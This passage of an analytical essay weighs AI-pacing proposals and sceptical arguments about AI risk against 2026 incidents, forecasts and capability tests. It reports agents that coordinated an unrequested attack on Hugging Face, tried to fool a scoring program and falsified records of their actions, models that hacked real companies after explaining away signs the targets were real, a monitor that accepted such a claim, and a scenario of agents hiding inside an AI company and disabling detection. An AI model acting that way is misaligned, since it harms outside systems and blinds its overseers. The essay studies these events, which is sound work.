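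Agreement came easily partly because the word "pacing" is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the principle, which he compares to flattening the curve of an epidemic, and prefers it to a pause that would leave everyone restarting from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets opponents attack measures nobody has proposed and supporters promise benefits no actual rule would bring. The November outline and the plan from Larsen and Dean partly address this complaint, since an auditor can check a number of days or a share of computing power.

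A company that slows down alone may also achieve very little. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Amodei's essay, doubts that the measures match the danger, and cites Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. The same is true of a short pause by one country. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a front-runner using its own lead to work on safety is one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it requires no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But such a pause would be short, since he estimates that the top companies are only a few months apart.

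Government pauses can last longer, and Bostrom lists many ways in which they could go wrong. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people will be less willing to stop when it matters. If it exempts national security, the most dangerous work will move to the armed forces. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a surveillance system that is itself dangerous. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because each day it is tempting to wait a little longer. The people in charge will seldom be very old or very sick, so they will seldom suffer from the delay themselves. These are good reasons to write an end date into any pause, though most of them apply much less to a 90-day wait.

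Other researchers consider pacing far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and that Amodei gives it too little attention. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Larsen and Dean, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, say that the year their own plan would gain is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that year to arrange something stronger.

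Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and takes its dangers very seriously, objects to the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei says Anthropic pulls its rivals towards better safety practices by leading the industry, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that even the industry's best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place. He thinks leading is still worth it, but his only evidence is his own judgement of Anthropic's record.

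Others distrust calls for pacing because of who makes them. Thompson (2026) observes in *Frontier Overhangs* that such calls may be sincere and that pacing would still benefit the leading companies. Embedded evaluators partly address Karpf's objection to self-policing, but evaluators who need a company's permission to enter are a weaker check than inspectors with a legal right of entry.

Much of the disagreement over delay comes from different forecasts of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people's views on whether to slow down are tied to how fast they expect AI to advance if nobody does. Someone who expects ordinary, gradual progress will think that slowing down postpones cures to prevent a danger that is decades away, while someone who expects AI to be improving itself within months will think a short delay is worth the lives lost to it. They could agree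 on the whole break-even calculation and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much danger a delay would remove.

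## Arguments that AI is less dangerous than feared

The less dangerous AI is, the less danger a delay could remove, and many informed people think AI poses little danger. They argue that machines have no wants, that developers can control them, that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, or that the case for catastrophe has too many gaps. The incidents of July to September 2026, when it emerged that AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, are a fair test of these arguments because all four were in print by 2025 and nobody could have shaped them to fit.

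### The break-ins of 2026

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task.

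OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a short summary that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

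The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved in the attack. They had so much text to read that they relied on AI to analyse it, mostly a model that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to calling such an arrangement independent. These limits are more likely to have kept misbehaviour out of the report than to have produced false findings of it.

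In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's later reruns.

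Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, saying that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had kept pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. It found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. A company's verdict on its own products deserves some suspicion, and METR has agreed to investigate separately. But this verdict is harsher than Anthropic's in July, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

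A faulty connection can't explain every incident, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

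### Machines without wants

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". His argument goes like this:

1. Animals, including people, fight for survival because billions of years of evolution prepared them to.
2. AI has no such history. It is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control.
3. AI therefore has no wants or goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.
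4. Something without goals cannot decide to kill anyone.

The third step has a problem because "goal" can mean either something a creature cares about or a result that a system's behaviour reliably works towards. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still finds moves that beat its opponent. The fear of losing control of AI depends only on the second kind of goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if the robot has no survival instinct, stopping people from switching it off serves its goal, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

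The agents at OpenAI had goals in this sense. They worked towards a passing score for days, tried new routes when old ones failed and divided the work among themselves. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they wanted anything in a richer sense.

Some people who share Andreessen's view answer that the only intent in such a case comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that developers train these systems to achieve objectives, and that the systems go to ever greater lengths to achieve them. The facts support this reply, since OpenAI asked for an attack on a practice program, not on another company. It also didn't ask any agent to sacrifice its own score for the others, but some did.

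Critics have a stronger case when they object to dramatic language. In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face hack as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" of agents. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, reports that his critics accused him of building castles in the sky. Taking a model's statements at face value is a subtler version of the same mistake. In July Anthropic treated the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation as evidence of what they believed, but in September it said that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the statements alone.

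Andreessen also complains that the fear of AI is unscientific because nobody says what would prove it wrong. This was a reasonable complaint in 2023, but by 2026 researchers could run experiments on the behaviour people feared. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its attack and edited what it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Sceptics can also check some of the forecasts. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written after she helped investigate the incident, Cotra (2026) predicts that AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

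The summer's incidents cast less doubt on Andreessen's first two premises. Neither investigation found agents that were trying to dominate people or wished them harm. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others, and the incidents don't make that fear less reasonable. But an agent can be dangerous without malice, just as most people who cause car crashes don't mean to hurt anyone.

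### Control through training

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, made a more technical case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Put as steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do to a human brain. Training adjusts all those numbers to make approved behaviour more likely.
2. Parents and societies have much cruder tools, and most children still grow up reasonably decent.
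3. Judgements about right and wrong fill the text from which models learn, so a model picks up human values early, before it is capable of much harm.
4. Developers can test a model in as many situations as they like and correct what they find.
5. AI systems will therefore mostly do what people want, and the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover is about 1 per cent.

Critics usually reply to the first premise that being able to change a number doesn't much help someone who doesn't know which one to change. Training also rewards whatever the developer measures, so if a model gets a high score by cheating and the grader doesn't notice, training makes cheating more likely.

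The third premise seems to be true, but it is less reassuring than Belrose and Pope expected, because a model can evidently learn what people value without acting on it. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that models cheated on tests even though they were aware that users would not want it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical.

The incidents also weaken the premise about testing. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe, because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It later searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a single cause.

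Other results from the same study favour Belrose and Pope. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. The researchers could also rewind a model to a chosen moment and replay its decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. So developers have unusual powers over their models, and these powers are improving the models' behaviour. But a system that still does serious harm in about three trials out of ten is not yet easy to control. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30 per cent figure may be a poor guide to their behaviour in the real world.

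A defender of their view could say that the Hugging Face test was unusually provocative. The agents had instructions to hack, and one LessWrong commenter, citing METR's report, notes that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break in the required way. Researchers already knew that impossible tasks encourage models to cheat. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an assistant that books flights. It is less reassuring about agents that do long and difficult work, because employers fairly often set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it beforehand.

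Monitoring may make up for some failures of training. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

### LeCun's better machine

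LeCun, by contrast, doesn't think that developers can make language models fully reliable. He starts from the way a language model writes, which is one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun adds that language models do not properly understand the physical world. He concludes that human-level AI will need a different design, in which a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones that best meet its objectives. Engineers could make some of those objectives guardrails that every plan must respect.

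The formula is correct, but its assumption that errors are permanent has turned out to be wrong, because models now check their work, notice mistakes and go back. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models never drifted from the exercise, though some tried to stop it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are longer still. LeCun may yet be right that language models will never master the physical world, but they don't need to master it to break into computers.

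LeCun's proposal for guardrails could be a real improvement, since it would build limits into the system rather than rely on training to instil them. But a guardrail can only act on the system's own prediction of what will happen. If engineers forbid a system to damage real computers and it mistakes them for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did, a plan that damages them will break no rule. LeCun's design would need a model of the world that stays accurate even when a mistake would make the task easier, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that.

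### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most influential of these arguments in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They object both to utopian and to catastrophic forecasts, because both treat AI as something like a separate species. In outline:

1. A technology changes the world only after companies have turned it into products and people have reorganised their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity.
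2. Capability is different from power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access, money and authority that people give it.
3. People won't give much power to a system that has not proved itself in less important work, especially where mistakes are costly.
4. There will therefore be time to notice dangerous faults and correct them.

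Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, for example through better cybersecurity. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is mundane or predictable.

The slow and patchy economic gains described earlier support the first premise, since they are much what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, objects instead that gradual effects don't logically show that a technology is like earlier ones. Factories also adopted electric motors slowly, but the motors never looked for ways around the factory's rules. The reply doesn't call for a slowdown, though. It argues that AI's strangeness makes it more important for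 the United States to stay in control of the technology and to build defences quickly.

The summer's events weakened the third premise most. The agents at OpenAI were still in testing, no customer had adopted them, and nobody had given them any authority over Hugging Face. Hacking ability also turns into power almost directly, because so many of the world's valuable systems can be reached through a network. An agent that can break into those systems can gain power over a hospital or a bank that never bought it.

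Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede much of this in their essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and therefore how quickly it could improve in a single field such as hacking.

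Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents are mainly a security problem. In their view, existing methods of AI control, which restrict and monitor an agent whatever its intentions, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They argue that extra money would achieve more if companies spent it on control than on alignment, and that companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar warning from researchers, who say better security alone won't prevent further incidents as agents improve.

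Kapoor and Narayanan also see the summer's events as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that society will get many small warnings before any large disaster. Agents misbehaved while they were still far from capable of serious harm and too clumsy to hide what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

Cotra draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents that set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit each new generation of models. Meanwhile, the company gives them more and more of its work, and governments come to depend on the results. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have had they been worried about human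 investigators instead of a scoring program. The next warning might therefore be much harder to see.

Both readings fit what happened. Kapoor and Narayanan better describe July 2026, when the agents did limited damage and investigators could reconstruct most of what they had done. Whether that pattern continues depends on whether agents get better at hiding their actions faster than companies get better at monitoring them, and a single incident isn't enough evidence to tell.

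Their framework also has an explicit exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That exception covers much of what is in dispute. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that Cotra put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, since employers adopt tools slowly, but the fear is about what happens inside AI companies, which adopt them fastest of all.

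### Gaps in the case for catastrophe

A sceptic doesn't have to show that AI is safe. It may be enough to show that the people predicting disaster have not made their case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out that case unusually clearly in a 2021 report. He broke it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it were true:

| Claim | Probability |
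|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms them in important fields | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it aligned will be much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| The result will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

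Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Laying out the argument like this shows how many things have to go wrong and where new evidence matters. Someone who is now certain of the first two claims, and changes no other estimate, gets about 10 per cent.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the support for claims that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe is much weaker than their defenders suppose. He has focused on two ideas behind these claims, that there will be an intelligence explosion and that AI systems will tend to seek power.

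In an intelligence explosion, AI would repeatedly improve itself at an ever faster pace. In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad argues that predicting one is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects progress to get harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at a steady rate took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s. Adding computing power also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains. For example, chess programs improved at a roughly constant rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

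The best reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but whether progress slows depends on how much harder. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes k times as much research as the one before. A doubling also lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so the next doubling takes k/2 times as long. If k is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into 48 months. Physical limits would stop the process sooner, but a great deal would have changed by then.

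For chips, an 18-fold increase over roughly 21 doublings means that k was only about 1.15. Thorstad's example therefore shows that progress slows when people do the research, because the number of people can't double every two years, but not that it would slow if the researchers were software. It doesn't show that an explosion is likely either, since AI research also needs experiments, and the computing power for those doesn't double just because the software improves. The argument leaves the explosion unproven, which is roughly what Thorstad set out to show.

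Thorstad makes a similar complaint about power-seeking in a 2024 working paper. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that intelligent agents will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem, which is roughly that most goals are easier to achieve with more options open. If one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to three, and an agent ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. A switched-off agent has only one outcome left, so most random goals favour staying on.

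However, developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and a system can keep its options open without overthrowing humanity. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the danger people use them to support. In 2024, Belrose and Pope made a related point about arguments that count the ways a model could turn out badly. Far more possible neural networks memorise their training examples than learn the general pattern, so by that count trained networks should fail on anything new. In practice, they cope quite well.

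The incidents of 2026 provide evidence from trained systems rather than from an imaginary agent. Mythos 5 looked for money and opened an email account because it needed them for the next step of its task. Agents at OpenAI gained access to systems nobody had assigned to them because the access might help their scores. Some resources and access are useful for almost any task, and these systems sought them without being told to. This supports the weaker half of the power-seeking claim without relying on a theorem.

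The stronger half of the claim, that damaging behaviour by AI systems will grow until humanity loses control, remains unsupported. In Anthropic's cases the models took only what the exercise seemed to require, and one model stopped when it realised the harm was real. One of the agents in METR's transcripts recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to join. None of this resembles a bid for lasting power over people. In Carlsmith's terms, the summer's incidents raised the probability that misaligned systems will do damaging things to get what they need. They provide much less evidence about whether humanity will lose control, so the most important part of Thorstad's challenge remains open.

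### What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert opinion gives some idea of how people who know the subject weigh these arguments, though it can't replace them. Katja Grace and colleagues published the best-known survey in January 2024, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Even so, about two-thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

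These figures refute the claim that only a fringe worries about extinction, but they are poor evidence of the actual risk. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited replied, and their answers varied greatly with the phrasing. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents were guessing.

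Knowing how AI works and forecasting are different skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine them in a 2022 tournament. Over several months, 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, exchanged arguments with 80 specialists in AI and other dangers. The institute later checked the forecasts of AI progress that had come due by mid-2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
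|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Average probability given to what actually happened on four tests of AI progress | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Expected year of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (it came in 2025) | 2035 | 2030 |

In the simplest break-even calculation, a year's delay has to reduce extinction risk by 0.37 percentage points. That is nearly all of the risk that the superforecasters estimate in the first row, but only about an eighth of the risk that the specialists estimate.

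The last two rows are a problem for anyone who relies on the superforecasters' low number, because they show that the superforecasters badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The specialists did better but also underestimated it. So did the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who thought AI would take more than twenty years to solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, when it took about three.

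The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so the specialists' short-term record doesn't show that they are right about extinction. A forecaster could misjudge when an AI would win a mathematics medal and still be right that AI won't wipe out humanity. The poor forecasts do weaken one reason for calm, the belief that dangerous capabilities are many decades away.

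Much of the disagreement seems to be about more than how fast AI will progress. In a later project, the institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to spend weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. The sceptics mostly doubted that a very bad outcome would come soon. Over the next thousand years, they put its chance at about 30 per cent, fairly close to the concerned group's estimate of about 40 per cent.

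The institute also asked which discovery before 2030 would most narrow the disagreement between the groups. The best candidate would be a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected even that to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

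## How earlier warnings about AI turned out

Optimists also argue that warnings about technology keep proving wrong. In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen writes that people have panicked about nearly every important invention, from electric light to the internet. If warnings about AI have the same record, he has good reason to discount the next one.

The argument is reasonable, since several bad forecasts are a reason to trust a forecaster less. But the result depends on which warnings are included. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned that leaded petrol would poison the public, and she was right. It was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021. The result also depends on what people predicted. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause but didn't forecast a disaster within that time, so the lack of one doesn't refute it.

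### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was publishing only a much smaller version because it worried about "malicious applications", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but many newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release.

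OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse. They found that the model's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles, but *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes that they found no malicious use of the versions then available. Five other groups had already copied the full model when OpenAI published it in November.

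OpenAI's warning proved wrong about GPT-2 but accurate, though early, about language models in general. The harms it listed arrived about four years later, with much better models, and so far have been more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand sites filled with unreliable AI-written articles, and spammers and fraudsters now use language models routinely.

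### The elections of 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in 2023 that the elections would be "a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting users from false AI content. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked false information, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

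In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But such cases were rarer and less effective than people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-made items that spread widely during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they changed a result. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the others could have been made cheaply without AI.

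This warning had a clear date, and it was wrong because propagandists had not been short of convincing fakes. People mostly believe a fake when it fits what they already think, and a misleading caption on a real photograph is often enough to convince them.

Later experiments point to a different danger, that chatbots could sway voters. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that talking to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. Campaigns made little use of such chatbots in 2024, so that year's elections are poor evidence about their effects.

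### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge most people lack to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026, and no such attack has come to light. But Amodei was predicting what AI might make possible, and researchers can test that without waiting for an attack.

Early tests found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In January 2024 researchers at RAND reported an exercise in which small teams planned an attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same month OpenAI published a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to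 GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance.

Researchers have since run larger trials with better models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with only the internet provided a comparison on four of the sets, and the novices with language models did better than them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which means many novices weren't getting the best out of them.

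Results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the required sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62.

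Amodei was therefore about half right. AI can now give a novice much of the knowledge, but in mid-2025 it couldn't give them the manual skill. The same kind of bottleneck delays new medicines, but here it protects people. It is unclear how long this protection will last, because the models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old.

### Jobs

Forecasts of mass job loss have a particularly poor record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do and didn't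 predict how many people would lose their work. By 2025 the country had over 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

Andreessen has an explanation for such failures, which he takes from standard economics:

1. Automation lets firms produce more with the same labour, so prices fall.
2. Customers have money left over and spend it on more of the same product or on something else.
3. Firms hire people to meet the new demand, often in jobs that nobody had imagined.
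4. Workers with better machines produce more, so employers who compete for them pay more.

History supports him so far. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, without lasting mass unemployment. But the third step assumes that people can do the new work better or more cheaply than machines. Tractors and lorries created plenty of new work that horses couldn't do, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Economists reply, correctly, that people would still find work while computing power was scarce, because it would be more profitable to reserve the machines for what they did best. But that work might not pay enough to live on.

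The most prominent recent forecast is still unresolved. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. US unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 per cent throughout 2025 and into early 2026. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

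Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Young people did seem about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain part of this. Slower hiring of beginners would be an early sign if Amodei's forecast is right, but the overall figures are still nowhere near it.

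### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, a decision similar to OpenAI's in 2019. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. It warned that other developers, possibly including less careful ones, would soon have similar models, and that the consequences could be severe.

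Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

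In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of even the faster trend.

Sceptics relied mostly on an experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave eight small, cheap models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that much of the ability was already widely available, and that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

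Fort's test was much easier than the task Anthropic had set, because he showed the models exactly where to look. In the OpenBSD case he also hinted at the kind of mistake. He later gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and only one reliably reported that the flaw was gone. Three reported a flaw every time. Using one of those three to scan millions of lines of code would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

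The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a fairer replication by the security company Semgrep. Its researchers gave larger models the right files and good tools but no hints, and none of the models found either flaw. The essay's evidence from other tests is mixed:

- **Writing attacks.** In a test based on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Mythos Preview achieved full control with 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 with one or two.
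- **General hacking.** GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, did about as well on AISI's simulated network and cost less to run.
- **Finding flaws in real software.** Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that the makers of Firefox fixed in April. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw, and Fort says AISLE then found six that it had missed.

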